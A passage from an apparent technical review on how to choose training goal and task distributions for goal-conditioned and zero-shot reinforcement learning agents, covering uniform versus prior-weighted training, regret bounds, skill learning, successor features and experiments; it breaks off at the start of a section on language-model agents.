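Matching p does no better than ignoring it, because each room adds p(g)/p(g) = 1 to the sum when the robot matches p, so the sum is 100 for any p. The robot saves time when the reward is in the likely room, but it loses as much time by almost never looking in the others.

If the designer doesn't know p, the uniform searcher needs the fewest attempts on average in the worst case: 100, wherever the reward is. Any other searcher visits some room on less than 1% of attempts, so it needs more than 100 on average if the reward is there. To produce a uniform searcher, Gupta and colleagues propose training the learner on hidden goals drawn uniformly, since the square-root rule turns a uniform p into a uniform ρ.

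When the designer's guess about p is right, the square-root searcher finds the reward about six times as fast as the searcher with the best worst case. Its own worst case is only 29% above the minimum, so in this example, insisting on the best worst case gives up a lot of speed for a small improvement.

The analysis also assumes that actions have predictable results and that the robot doesn't remember which rooms it has ruled out. A robot with a memory would need an average of 50.5 attempts if it tried the rooms in random order, and 6 if it tried the likely room first.

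### When someone states the goal

A robot told to go to "Room 73" doesn't have to find out which room is its goal, so the 1/ρ(g) term doesn't apply to it. Gupta and colleagues likewise note that goal-conditioned agents don't learn to explore efficiently to find out which goal they should reach. The square-root rule and the minimax result are therefore not evidence about how to train an agent that is told its goal.

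A similar formula can hold for stated goals, but it needs assumptions about learning. Let p be the training distribution again, and suppose that m practice runs to a room bring the robot's regret there down to c/m. Suppose also that practice in one room doesn't help in any other. After n runs in total, the target regret is

Σ q(g) · c / (n · p(g)).

This has the same form as the search time, so the best p is proportional to √q if the designer knows q. Without that knowledge, a uniform p gives the best worst case.

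That last conclusion requires c to be the same for every room. Suppose c is 1 for 99 rooms and 100 for a room with a keypad. With 100,000 runs spread evenly, each room gets 1,000, so regret is 0.1% in the ordinary rooms and 10% in the keypad room. Practising each room in proportion to its c minimises the worst-case regret. The keypad room then gets about half of the runs, and regret is about 0.2% in every room. So even in this simple model, the minimax choice equalises regret, which equal practice does only if all goals are equally hard to learn.

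### A bound for stated goals

Yang and colleagues do give an argument for uniform training on stated goals. Their agent learns from recordings by weighted imitation, which means that it copies recorded actions but gives more weight to those that turned out better than expected. They compare it with an expert policy that does well on every goal. With training data from p and requests from q, the agent falls short of the expert by at most

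[2R_max/(1−γ)²] · (imitation loss + expert gap + shift + sampling error),

where R_max is the largest reward per step.

- The imitation loss is the average difference between the agent's choice of actions and the weighted recordings.
- The expert gap is the difference between the weighted recordings and the expert.
- The shift is twice the total-variation distance between the training and target distributions, so it lies between 0 and 2.
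- The sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m as the number of examples m grows.

To prove this, Yang and colleagues first show that two policies have similar returns if they choose similar actions in the situations that the expert visits. The difference between the agent's actions and the expert's is at most the imitation loss plus the expert gap. Both are averages over training pairs of a starting situation and a goal. Averaging over target pairs instead adds at most the shift.

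The shift is the only term that involves the unknown target, so Yang and colleagues look for training weights that make its largest value as small as possible. They assume that no pair has a target probability above some cap C, and prove that uniform weights are best. With N pairs in all, the worst shift is then

2 · (1 − 1/(C · N)).

The room example shows why when every run starts at the dock. Suppose each of the 100 rooms can make up at most 10% of requests. The worst target then consists of ten rooms, requested equally often. Under uniform training, those rooms have 10% of the training weight in total, so the total-variation distance is 90% and the shift is 1.8. Under any other weights, the ten rarest rooms have less than 10% in total, so a target made up of those rooms gives a larger shift.

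### How weak the guarantee is

A shift of 1.8 is close to the maximum of 2. If one room had 90% of the training weight and the others shared the rest, the ten rarest rooms would have about 1% between them and the shift would be 1.98. Uniform weights therefore reduce the term by only 9% compared with this very uneven distribution.

The factor multiplying the shift makes the bound even looser. Yang and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.98 and rewards of at most 1 in their experiments, so no policy can lose more than 50. The factor is 5,000, so a shift of 1.8 adds 9,000 to the bound. The shift adds less than 50 only if the cap is so low that even the most concentrated target covers 99.5% of the goals, and a designer who can assume that already knows the target almost exactly.

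The density-ratio bound gives a more useful guarantee under the same assumption. If no room gets more than 10% of requests and every room has 1% of the training weight, no ratio exceeds 10, so target regret is at most ten times training regret. If the agent fails 0.1% of the time in training, it fails on at most 1% of requests. With the uneven training distribution, the ratio can reach 99, and the same training failure rate only guarantees that the agent fails on at most 9.9% of requests.

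Uniform training minimizes the worst-case value of both bounds. However, further training cannot reduce the shift, just as it could not reduce the total-variation term for the cellar rooms.

### Experiments with re-weighted goals

Yang and colleagues built these ideas into GOAT, which extends an earlier weighted-imitation method, WGCSL. It would be difficult to estimate how often each pair of a situation and a goal appears in the data, so GOAT trains five value networks and uses their disagreement as a sign of rarity. It gives more weight to examples on which the networks disagree.

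They first tested it on their point-moving task, where most training goals lay on a half-circle. The table gives success rates on the full circle before the slash and on a circle twice as wide after it.

| Recordings | Plain imitation | Pessimistic method | WGCSL | GOAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 clean | 67% / 45% | 39% / 1% | 82% / 40% | 86% / 48% |
| 10 noisy | 29% / 6% | 52% / 16% | 94% / 53% | 94% / 69% |
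| 50 noisy | 57% / 10% | 84% / 75% | 96% / 81% | 100% / 92% |

GOAT did best. On the wider circle, it reached 69% and 92% with the two noisy datasets, and a tuned version of WGCSL came close with 63% and 91%. With clean recordings, the gap between GOAT and the untuned WGCSL on that circle was smaller than the variation between random seeds.

The larger benchmark has 26 tasks in which a simulated robot arm or hand reaches, pushes, slides or lifts. Nine use familiar goals and 17 use unfamiliar ones. For example, in the pushing data, objects appear only on the right side of a table, and the unfamiliar tasks start or end on the left.

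| Method | 9 familiar tasks | 17 unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 59.5% | 21.7% |
| Pessimistic method | 68.7% | 46.5% |
| WGCSL | 88.1% | 62.1% |
| GOAT | 90.3% | 67.9% |
| GOAT with a modified value estimate | 91.2% | 70.9% |

The re-weighting accounts for a small part of this. Yang and colleagues started from plain imitation and added the components one at a time. On the unfamiliar tasks, average success rose by 49 percentage points in total, of which the disagreement weights added 4.5 and favouring actions that turned out well added 24.3. The strength of the disagreement weights also had to be tuned separately for each group of tasks.

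The theorem about uniform weights probably doesn't explain even the 4.5 points. GOAT's disagreement weights range only from 0.5 to 1, so they can at most halve an imbalance. If one goal is 100 times as common as another, it still counts for at least 50 times as much. Most of the unfamiliar tasks also use pairs that never occur in the data. Re-weighting cannot give those pairs any weight, so the shift is 2 whatever the weights are.

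Yang and colleagues offer another explanation, which seems more plausible. The weights favoured examples that the policy imitated badly and examples whose goal was far away. Unfamiliar goals also tend to be farther away, so the agent got more practice at the kind of task it was tested on.

### Skills as a starting point

Some agents continue to learn after they receive a new reward. In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) ask what such an agent should learn beforehand if an adversary will choose the reward. They study methods that learn a set of skills without any reward. Each skill is a policy, and an observer should be able to tell which skill the agent is using from the situations it visits. These methods maximise the mutual information between skill and situation, which is the average KL divergence of each skill's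 occupancy from the average occupancy of all the skills.

The result depends on a specific rule for adaptation. The agent starts with occupancy ρ and learns the reward. It then moves to the occupancy ρ* that minimises

regret of ρ* + KL(ρ* ‖ ρ).

The second term penalises moving away from the starting behaviour. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the best starting behaviour for the worst-case reward has the average occupancy of the skills that maximise mutual information.

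1. Let ρ⁺ be the occupancy of the best policy for the reward. The agent can always switch to it completely, which leaves no regret and costs KL(ρ⁺ ‖ ρ).
2. For any achievable ρ⁺, the adversary can choose the reward r(s) = log(ρ⁺(s)/ρ(s)). Moving to any ρ* then costs at least KL(ρ⁺ ‖ ρ) + KL(ρ* ‖ ρ⁺), so nothing is cheaper than switching completely.
3. The worst-case cost of a start is therefore its largest KL divergence from any achievable occupancy. By a classic result in information theory, the start that minimises this is the average of the skills with the highest mutual information.

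Suppose the robot can reach any of 100 rooms instantly and stay there. The best starting policy is then uniform, and the penalty for switching to any room is log 100, or 4.6. If the starting policy instead spends 90% of its time in one room and the reward is in another, the penalty is 6.9. That is 1.5 times the minimum, whereas the same imbalance made a hidden goal ten times as hard to find, so how much uniformity matters depends heavily on how the agent adapts.

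When travel takes time, the best start is generally not uniform over situations. Suppose the robot can stay at the dock or go to Room A or Room B, and travelling to either room takes half of the run, during which the robot is still at the dock. The best start uses the three behaviours equally often, so it spends two thirds of its time at the dock and one sixth in each room. No policy could spend equal time in all three places, because the robot always spends at least half of the run at the dock.

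Eysenbach and colleagues describe the adaptation rule as idealised. It corresponds to a learning step directly in the space of occupancies and ignores how the agent would collect data or adjust its network. They also prove that the skills usually don't include the best policy for every reward. Each skill is best for some reward, but under a mild condition there are at most as many distinct skills as situations, while the number of policies that are best for some reward can grow exponentially with the number of situations. With 100 situations and four actions in each, there could be up to 4¹⁰⁰ such policies but at most 100 distinct skills. An agent that only picks its best existing skill will therefore do badly on many rewards.

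### Uniform over what?

All of these arguments start from a fixed list of goals or situations, and what counts as uniform depends on the list. Suppose one hall takes up half of the building's floor area and 99 equal rooms share the rest. The hall gets 1% of the training goals if they are drawn uniformly from the list of rooms, and 50% if they are drawn uniformly from points on the map. If the designer draws training goals by room and people choose points on the map, the hall's density ratio is 50. If the two methods are swapped, the largest ratio is about 2.

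Gupta and colleagues' theory contains two conflicting uniform distributions, one over end points and one over routes. To cover tasks such as reaching one room while avoiding another, they also consider rewards for following one exact route, and show that the best searcher then chooses uniformly among routes. Suppose a robot in a corridor takes ten steps, each to the left or the right. There are 1,024 routes but only 11 end points. If the robot chooses uniformly among routes, it ends where it started about 25% of the time and at the far right about 0.1% of the time. If it chooses uniformly among end points, it reaches each one about 9% of the time.

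Weighting goals equally also doesn't define what counts as reaching one. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* compares three criteria: arriving before a deadline, being at the goal at an exact time, and returning to the goal as often as possible. The best policy can differ between them, for example when an agent can cross a river by a risky jump or a slower bridge. No method of learning skills suits all three. A method that compares whole routes counts skills as diverse even if they end in the same place, but such skills are useless if the reward depends only on where the agent ends up.

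The problem is harder when the agent has to learn its own description of goals. *Imagine Beyond!* (Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier, 2025) studies agents that see only images. A network compresses each image into a short code, and the agent draws codes at random as its training goals. Because the network learns from images the agent has already seen, most codes describe places the agent visits often. The agent then practises going to those places, which produces more images of them.

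Castanet and colleagues' method, DRAG, trains a second network to give more weight to images that the first network represents badly. The codes, and therefore the goals, then spread towards uniform coverage of the environment. They tested DRAG in four mazes and on a robot arm confined by walls, and measured success on test goals spaced evenly over the true positions. DRAG did significantly better than both RIG and Skew-Fit. RIG, which does not weight images, got stuck in a small part of each environment. Skew-Fit, which weights images by their estimated rarity, often got further than RIG but was unstable.

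This makes uniform coverage achievable for an agent that starts without a map, but what counts as uniform still depends on how the goals are described, and someone has to decide which differences between them matter. Castanet and colleagues chose physical position as the standard for the test. In a kitchen, a grid of positions would count every patch of floor as a separate goal and might not distinguish a cooker that is on from one that is off.

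### Unreachable goals

A list of goals that is easy to write down may contain many impossible ones. In the search problem, a single unreachable room makes the worst case infinitely bad for every searcher, so the minimax criterion no longer favours any of them. For stated goals, an impossible goal always has zero regret, so it doesn't weaken the guarantee, but it uses up practice and can mislead the learner.

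*Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (Yang and Pajarinen, 2025) describes how this happens when an agent learns from recordings. To learn trips that no single recording shows, many methods pair each recorded action with a goal drawn uniformly from the whole dataset. If the recordings come from ten separate buildings in equal amounts, the goal is unreachable in 90% of these pairs. Even when the goal is reachable, the recorded action may lead away from it. Offline methods usually keep the policy close to the recorded actions, so the agent learns to imitate actions that don't lead to the goal.

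Their remedy is to draw goals that look reachable more often.

1. Use hindsight relabelling to pair each recorded action with goals known to be reachable.
2. Pair actions with random goals as well. These pairs are an unknown mixture of reachable and unreachable ones.
3. Train a classifier to recognise reachable pairs from the estimated number of steps to the goal. The training corrects for the reachable pairs hidden in the mixture, which would otherwise count as failures.
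4. Draw training goals in proportion to a weight that rises with the classifier's score.

On six simulated tasks with a robot arm or hand, this significantly improved performance, by nearly 50% on one block-turning task. The method starts from random pairs but then makes them much less uniform, so the result favours broad training goals over strictly uniform ones.

This remedy can also reduce practice on goals that are possible, because the classifier relies on the agent's current estimates. A room behind a keypad may look unreachable until the robot has learned the code, and practicing that goal less makes the robot less likely to learn it. The Craftax agents faced a stricter version of this trade-off because they received only goals they had already reached. A designer who knows that a goal is possible can set a minimum share of training for it.

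### Practice on goals nobody needs

Uniform training can also waste runs on goals that nobody asks for. In the earlier model, where regret is c/m, suppose c is 1 in every room and people only ever ask for ten of the 100 rooms. With 100,000 runs, uniform training gives each room 1,000 runs and a regret of 0.1%. Training on the ten rooms alone would give each of them 10,000 runs and a regret of 0.01%.

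A designer who suspects which rooms matter can compromise between these extremes. If half of the runs go to the ten likely rooms and the other half are spread uniformly over all rooms, regret is about 0.018% in the likely rooms and 0.2% in the others. The largest possible density ratio rises from 100 to 200. The designer gets most of the benefit of a correct guess, while a wrong guess at most doubles the regret in any room compared with uniform training.

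The loss is smaller when practice on one goal helps with another, as it does for rooms that share a corridor. Experiments by Gupta and colleagues suggest that even rather irrelevant practice can help. Three kinds of simulated agent (a point moving in a plane, a two-legged runner and a four-legged walker) invented their own tasks by learning distinguishable skills. The researchers then tested how fast the agents learned new tasks that people had chosen. Many of the invented tasks amounted to jumping or falling over and didn't fully cover the test tasks, but the agents still learned the test tasks faster than agents that started from scratch. The point and the runner eventually matched agents trained on hand-designed tasks of the right kind, although the walker did not. Hand-designed tasks of the wrong kind often led to worse results than the invented ones.

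Those invented tasks were broad but not uniform, so the experiments support training on varied tasks more than they support weighting tasks equally. Tasks can also be too varied. If they are arbitrary reward vectors instead of places to reach, sampling them uniformly can leave the agent little signal to learn from.

Skills that nobody uses weaken the theoretical guarantees too. The main results of *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL* assume that people choose goals uniformly, but an appendix extends them to other goal distributions. In both cases, an important quantity is how evenly people's goals make use of the skills. Let δ be the total-variation distance between the actual use of the skills and equal use. The mutual information that the agent achieved in training can then differ from the mutual information between people's goals and its behaviour by at most

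h(δ) + δ · log(N² · (N − 1)),

where N is the number of possible outcomes and h(δ) = −δ log δ − (1 − δ) log(1 − δ). With 100 skills and 100 outcomes, neither quantity can exceed log 100, or 4.6. If people's goals use 70 of the skills equally and never use the other 30, δ is 0.3 and the bound is about 4.75, so it gives no information about how useful the skills will be.

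## Priors over tasks other than the uniform one

A designer who has some idea of what people will ask for can express it as a task prior, a distribution over goals or reward functions that stands in for the unknown target distribution. The designer then trains the agent to maximize its average performance under this prior. This Bayesian approach improves performance on likely targets but gives less protection against unlikely ones.

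### The price of hedging

Suppose the designer can think of ten uses for the robot, such as post rounds, cleaning, night patrols and emergencies. Each use i has its own goal distribution qᵢ, and training draws goals from the mixture

p(g) = Σ λᵢ · qᵢ(g),

where the weights λᵢ add up to 1. Since p(g) is at least λᵢ · qᵢ(g), the density ratio qᵢ(g)/p(g) never exceeds 1/λᵢ, and so

regret under qᵢ ≤ ε/λᵢ.

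When training weights K uses equally, the failure rate in any one use is at most K times the training failure rate. With ten uses, a training failure rate of 0.1% guarantees a failure rate of at most 1% in each use, and therefore in any blend of them. Uniform training on 100 rooms is the special case of 100 uses with one room each, so its multiplier is 100. If 2% of requests fit none of the ten uses, they add at most 2 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

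Suppose the designer considers emergencies unlikely and gives them a weight of 1%, leaving 11% for each of the other nine uses. The guarantee for those nine improves slightly, from 1% to 0.91%, but the guarantee for emergencies worsens from 1% to 10%. The robot can reach that 10% if emergencies involve rooms that no other use includes. If cleaning sends it to the same rooms as emergencies do, in the same proportions, the ratio for emergencies is 1/(0.01 + 0.11), or about 8, instead of 100.

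If the weights are also the designer's probabilities for the ten uses, the training regret ε equals the regret the designer should expect in the target. But in the earlier model, where regret is c/m after m practice runs, this average is lowest when practice is proportional to the square root of the probability, not to the probability itself. If the uses share no rooms and are equally hard, emergencies should then get 3.2% of the practice instead of 1%. This reduces regret in emergencies by 69% and raises it elsewhere by about 2%.

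### The cost of a wrong prior

A prior matters more when the agent has to work out its task by trial and error. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, study the prior's effect on Thompson sampling. At each step, the agent draws one possible task from its current beliefs, takes the best action for that task, and updates its beliefs using the reward it receives.

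Let TV be the total-variation distance between the true prior and the one the agent uses, and let B be the largest possible difference between the average rewards of two actions. Over H steps, the wrong prior changes the expected total reward by at most

2 · H² · TV · B.

The proof compares an agent that has the right prior with one that has the wrong prior.

1. After the same history, the chance that the two agents choose different actions is at most the total-variation distance between their current beliefs.
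2. Averaged over the histories that the right prior produces, this distance is at most 2 · TV.
3. Over H steps, the two runs therefore diverge with probability at most 2H · TV. Diverging costs at most H · B.

With ten steps, rewards between 0 and 1 and a TV of 1%, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 10. For an agent that is told its goal, the total-variation bound adds only H · TV, or 0.1. The bound for Thompson sampling is larger because an early difference in actions also changes what the agent learns afterwards, and it is uninformative once TV exceeds 1/(2H), which is 5% here. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that some pairs of priors cause a loss of about H² · TV/2, so the bound must grow with H² in general.

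Over a very long run, the agent's prior only needs to give the real task some positive probability (a "grain of truth"), because evidence eventually corrects the rest. A short run doesn't leave time for that correction. In a simulation with six actions and ten steps per task, agents that estimated the prior from earlier tasks soon did better than one that kept a wrong prior. After 5,000 exploratory tasks, an agent that learned both the average rewards and how the rewards of different actions were correlated performed nearly as well as one with the right prior, while an agent that learned only the averages levelled off much lower.

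### A prior over reward functions

People can also specify a task by its reward function, which gives a reward r(s) for each situation s. The agent then doesn't have to infer the task but needs a compact way to represent it. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, the agent converts the reward function into a short list of numbers, the code z = Φ(r), and follows a policy π_z that it learned beforehand.

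Researchers usually test such agents on the average return over a set of tasks, but train them for something else because the distribution of later tasks is unknown. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, proposes choosing a prior β over reward functions and maximising

average over r drawn from β of V(π_Φ(r), r).

This is the training average J_p with reward functions as goals and β in place of p. If codes could be arbitrarily long, the agent could use the whole reward function as its code and learn the best policy for each one. If code length is limited, some reward functions must share a policy, and the prior determines which ones should.

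Ollivier considers four main priors. Each uses only quantities that the designer can estimate from recordings.

| Prior | A random task |
|---|---|
| White noise | Every place has its own random reward, unrelated to the others |
| Smooth (Dirichlet) | Rewards are random, but similar in situations that follow one another in the recordings |
| Single goal | One recorded situation pays a reward and the rest pay nothing |
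| Scattered goals | A few recorded situations have random rewards or penalties |

In the smooth prior, closeness depends on how the robot can move, not on position on a map. Rooms 14 and 41 share a wall but are 60 metres apart for the robot, so their rewards can be very different. In the single-goal prior, the reward for reaching the goal situation s is 1/ρ(s), where ρ(s) is the share of recorded steps spent there. Without this scaling, every value would be zero in a continuous space, because the chance of hitting an exact point is usually zero. With suitable scaling, the scattered prior approaches white noise as the number of goals grows.

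### Tasks that share a code

For any code, the best policy is the one that is optimal for the average reward function of the tasks that share that code. This follows because a fixed policy's return is linear in the reward. Its average return over several tasks therefore equals its return on their average reward, so the same policy maximises both.

For example, suppose "go to Room A" and "go to Room B" share a code, and the prior gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. Averaged over the two tasks, the reward is 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B. If the robot has time to reach only one room, its best policy is to always go to A. This policy succeeds on 60% of tasks, whereas randomly choosing A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time would succeed on 52%.

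This policy is optimal under the prior but never reaches B. If every real request is for B, the density ratio for B is 1/0.4 = 2.5. The training regret is 40%, so the density-ratio bound is 2.5 × 40% = 100%, which equals the actual regret. If "go to A" and "avoid A" share a code and are equally likely, their rewards cancel, and training gives the agent no reason to prefer any behaviour.

Ollivier points out that uncertainty about the reward doesn't make the policy more cautious. If the average reward has a reachable maximum, the agent goes straight there and stays. To discourage this, a designer can add a penalty for variation in return across tasks. Under the white-noise prior, this penalty favours policies that spread their time over more places, but it isn't obvious how to turn the penalty into a training method.

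### The prior behind successor features

Successor features rely on the reward being a weighted sum of chosen features φ. When it isn't, the usual approach is to find the closest such sum, φ · z, by least squares and use the best policy for that sum. Ollivier proves that, for given features, this is the best use of the code z under the white-noise prior. Many reward functions have the same code, but the parts that the features miss average out to zero, so the average reward is φ · z. The smooth prior leads to the same rule if the fit also accounts for how rewards change from one step to the next.

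For single goals, the rule can fail badly. Suppose the only feature is the robot's distance from the dock along a corridor, and the goal is at 40 metres. The fitted reward is a positive multiple of distance, so the best policy for it sends the robot to the far end of the corridor. But every goal has a different code, so under a single-goal prior the code identifies the goal exactly, and the best policy given this code stops the robot at 40 metres.

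### Why random rewards can produce narrow features

The features can also be learned. For white noise and the smooth prior, Ollivier shows that maximising the average return amounts to repeating two steps:

- train each policy π_z to maximise φ · z;
- change the features so that φ · z rises in the situations that π_z visits.

VISR, an earlier method for learning distinguishable skills, does the same thing except that it scales the features and codes differently. The process reinforces itself because the agent visits places with high feature values more often, and those visits raise the values further.

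The result is easiest to see with a single feature and a robot that can travel instantly between 100 rooms. When z is positive, the robot goes to the room where the feature is highest, and training raises the feature's value there. When z is negative, it goes to the room where the feature is lowest, and training lowers the value further. Eventually the feature is non-zero in only two rooms. Given a new reward function, the robot compares the rewards in those two rooms and goes to the better one.

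The two-room feature is the best use of one number under white noise. If rewards have mean zero and standard deviation σ, the expected reward in the better of two rooms is 0.56σ. A feature that is +1 in half of the rooms and −1 in the other half identifies only the half with the higher average, where the expected reward is 0.08σ. But the two-room feature is nearly useless for single goals, because it gives 98 of the 100 goals the same code, zero, so the robot can reach at most three of them when asked. A feature with a different value in each room could distinguish all 100. The smooth prior leaves this problem in place and only moves the two rooms further apart, because neighbouring rooms now have similar rewards.

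Ollivier therefore suggests mixing priors, which only requires choosing one at random at each training step. With four equally weighted priors, the mixture bound implies that the average regret under each is at most four times the training regret. But training regret can only fall so far when the code is short. For example, a robot that knew all 100 white-noise rewards would earn about 2.5σ on average, compared with 0.56σ for one given the best one-number code. The priors also need comparable scales, because tasks with larger rewards count for more in the average.

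The paper proves that these objectives can guide training directly and describes algorithms for doing so, but reports no experiments. It argues that a mixture of these priors has the best chance of covering the tasks people will set, but doesn't prove that it will cover them. It is also unclear how far mixing prevents narrow features. Di Ventura and colleagues note that many zero-shot methods make a similar assumption, that sufficiently varied random rewards in training will cover the rewards in use.

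The choice of prior may matter less when the agent has to stay close to recorded behaviour. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (Ollivier, 2025) proves that the same features are optimal for random goals, Gaussian rewards and scattered rewards if a strong penalty keeps the policy near a reference policy.

### Weak signals from random task vectors

Many zero-shot methods learn d features φ and train policies on rewards φ · z, with the task vector z drawn uniformly from all directions. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal size, this is equivalent to the white-noise prior, because the length of z doesn't affect which policy is best. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) argues that such tasks give the agent too little signal to learn from.

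Write ψ^π for the successor features of policy π from the start of a run, so that its return on task z is ψ^π · z. An agent can learn which policy is better only if their returns differ. Let T be the total variance of ψ^π across policies, added up over its d coordinates. Then

average over z of the variance in return across policies = T/d.

The squared coordinates of z add up to 1, so each averages 1/d, and the product of two different coordinates averages zero. The average variance is therefore the sum of the variances of the coordinates of ψ^π, divided by d. If behaviour varies in only ten directions, with a variance of 1 in each, the average variance is 0.2 for d = 50 and 0.01 for d = 1,000. The typical difference between policies falls from about 0.45 to 0.1.

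The average goes to zero as d grows only if T grows more slowly than d. Bendib and colleagues justify this slower growth by assuming that the environment stays fixed, so that additional features eventually capture less new variation. If the feature vector's norm has a bound that doesn't depend on d, T is bounded and the average falls at least as fast as 1/d. But if the norm can grow in proportion to √d, T can grow in proportion to d, and the average need not go to zero.

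Small differences between policies' returns do harm only when training errors are large by comparison. In the example with ten directions, the part of z outside them adds the same amount to every policy's return, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The part within them is shorter than z but still points in a uniformly random direction, so a learner that made no errors would lose nothing. The proposition therefore gives a reason to expect difficulty when learned values are noisy, but it doesn't prove that training fails.

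### Tasks from recorded behaviour

Bendib and colleagues instead derive training tasks from what agents did in the recordings.

1. Pick random stretches of the recordings, of different lengths.
2. For each stretch, add up the discounted features and scale the result to length 1. Among all task vectors of length 1, this one gives the stretch its highest score.
3. Fit a smooth distribution, made up of several bell curves, to these vectors and draw training tasks from it.

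For example, a recording of the robot driving to the canteen and waiting there produces a task that rewards being in the canteen. The recorded route needn't be the best one, because the agent is trained to find the best policy for that task.

They tested the method on three simulated bodies, the two-legged Cheetah and Walker, which move in a plane, and the four-legged Quadruped. Each had four test tasks, such as running backwards, flipping or jumping. The recordings contained 10 million steps per body and came from an agent that sought out unfamiliar situations. The seven baselines learned their features in different ways, such as reconstructing the situation or predicting what would happen next. All of them drew task vectors uniformly. Replacing the uniform tasks with behaviour-derived ones raised performance by 20% on average. It helped in 13 of 15 comparisons and made little difference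 in the other two.

A further experiment compared several ways of using the recordings.

| Source of training tasks | Cheetah | Walker | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform directions | 464 ± 60 | 560 ± 42 | 634 ± 124 |
| Whole recordings | 482 ± 37 | 488 ± 11 | 421 ± 30 |
| Stretches of recordings | 512 ± 24 | 579 ± 25 | 678 ± 43 |
| Distribution fitted to stretches | 579 ± 25 | 611 ± 23 | 704 ± 64 |

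Using whole recordings was worse than uniform sampling for two of the three bodies. A long recording mixes many behaviours, and Quadruped has trouble recovering from failures, which then dominate the task. The fitted distribution did better than the stretches themselves, probably because it also produces tasks between the recorded ones. Its advantage over uniform sampling was clear for Cheetah, but for Quadruped it was small compared with the variation between runs.

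The baselines got much worse as the number of features rose from 50 to 1,000, and for Cheetah and Walker they almost failed at 750 and above. Performance with behaviour-derived tasks stayed fairly stable. This fits the proposition, but more features don't always hurt performance. *BFM-Zero* (2025) trained a simulated humanoid with task vectors of 32 to 1,024 numbers and found no general decline at the larger sizes. The largest model did badly on some movement tasks when it calculated the task vector directly from the reward, but after a search for better task vectors, it matched or beat smaller models on the tasks tested. So the model had already learned suitable behaviour, but the direct calculation had missed the task vector that produced it. The humanoid collected new experience during training, while the agents in Bendib and colleagues' experiments learned only from recordings.

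### Targets outside the recordings

Behaviour-derived tasks work well if people ask for the kinds of behaviour in the recordings. Bendib and colleagues acknowledge that the method may under-represent behaviour that is possible but rare in the data. Their experiments barely test this weakness, because the test tasks were physically natural movements and the recordings came from an agent that explored widely. A log of a delivery robot's ordinary work would produce a much narrower prior.

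An agent that learns from recordings can still fail when its training tasks are drawn uniformly, because it has no evidence about actions the recordings never show. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, examined forward-backward representations, a zero-shot method that learns its features together with predictions of which states each policy will visit. In a maze, the method's value estimates rose as the recordings became fewer and less varied, even though its policies performed poorly. When Jeen removed every leftward move from the data, the method overestimated the value of those moves and failed to reach either of two goals. A version that lowered the values of unseen actions reached both.

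The behaviour-derived prior has a greater drawback when the agent has to join pieces of different recordings, as on the trip from the dock to the archive. A task that rewards both leaving the dock quickly and reaching the archive may be rare among tasks derived from single stretches of recording. Uniform sampling might include it, though with a weak signal.

A designer can hedge by drawing 10% of the tasks uniformly. The mixture bound then guarantees that no target's density ratio is more than ten times what it would be under uniform sampling. However, when Bendib and colleagues mixed in uniform tasks, performance fell for almost all methods, most clearly for Cheetah and Walker. Their tests measured how much this hedge hurts performance on familiar kinds of behaviour, but not whether it helps on unfamiliar ones.

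No task prior can make up for features that leave out information the reward depends on. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) proves that the forward-backward policy is optimal for the part of the reward that the features can express. Suppose the features are the same in Rooms 72 and 73, and both rooms are equally common in the data. A reward for reaching Room 73 is then treated as half that reward in each room, so the robot may go to Room 72 every time.

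### What each choice assumes about the target

| Training tasks | Assumption about the target | A target that fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| All listed goals equally | Requests come from the list, in any proportions | A goal missing from the list |
| Mixture of candidate uses | The target is one of the uses or a blend of them | A use nobody thought of |
| White noise | Rewards in different places are unrelated | "Stay anywhere on the top floor" |
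| Smooth rewards | Situations a step apart have similar rewards | "Wait at the door but don't cross the threshold" |
| Single goals | Each task is one place to reach | "Reach B and avoid A" |
| Scattered goals | Only a few places matter | "Drive slowly everywhere" |
| Recorded behaviour | People want the kinds of thing the recordings show | A trip that no recording includes |

The priors over reward functions also assume that the reward depends only on the current situation. A goal such as "visit the canteen before the archive" doesn't fit any of them unless the description of the situation includes where the robot has already been.

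The designer can check some of these assumptions with even a short log of real requests. If each of 300 independent requests fits one of the ten uses, the designer can be 95% confident that at most 1% of such requests fall outside them.

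## Language-model agents trained on some tasks and used on others

An agent built on a language model gets its goals as sentences, such as "buy a red cotton shirt for under $30", and acts by writing text that a program turns into searches, clicks or commands. A designer can list the rooms in a building and count how often people ask for each one, but people rarely type exactly the same request twice, so almost no sentence from real use appears in the training record. Nobody can write down p or q over sentences, and a density ratio estimated from exact matches would be infinite almost everywhere.

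### Grouping sentences by what they require

Grouping the sentences can make the ratio finite again. Let φ(g) be the group that sentence g belongs to, such as all requests to find and buy an item that meets some conditions. If regret is the same for every sentence in a group, the earlier proof works with groups in place of goals:

target regret ≤ W_φ · ε,

where W_φ is the largest ratio of a group's share of the target to its share of training. W_φ never exceeds the ratio W over single sentences, because a group's ratio is an average of the ratios of its members. If shopping requests make up 10% of training and 50% of use, their ratio is 5, even if no request ever recurs.

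The difficult part is the assumption about equal regret. If a designer puts all requests into one group, the ratio is 1 for every target, but the assumption then means that training performance carries over to every target. Experiments with language-model agents help by showing which differences between tasks affect performance.

### From easy tasks to hard ones

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models, the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, in five text environments. The agent shops in a simulated online store in WebShop, answers questions using a search engine in SearchQA, crafts Minecraft items in TextCraft, does household chores in ALFWorld, and moves around a grid world in BabyAI.

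The first experiment kept the environment fixed and trained on only easy or only hard tasks, classified by how well the untrained 7B model did on them. The table gives the 7B model's scores out of 100 on hard test tasks.

| Environment | Before training | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
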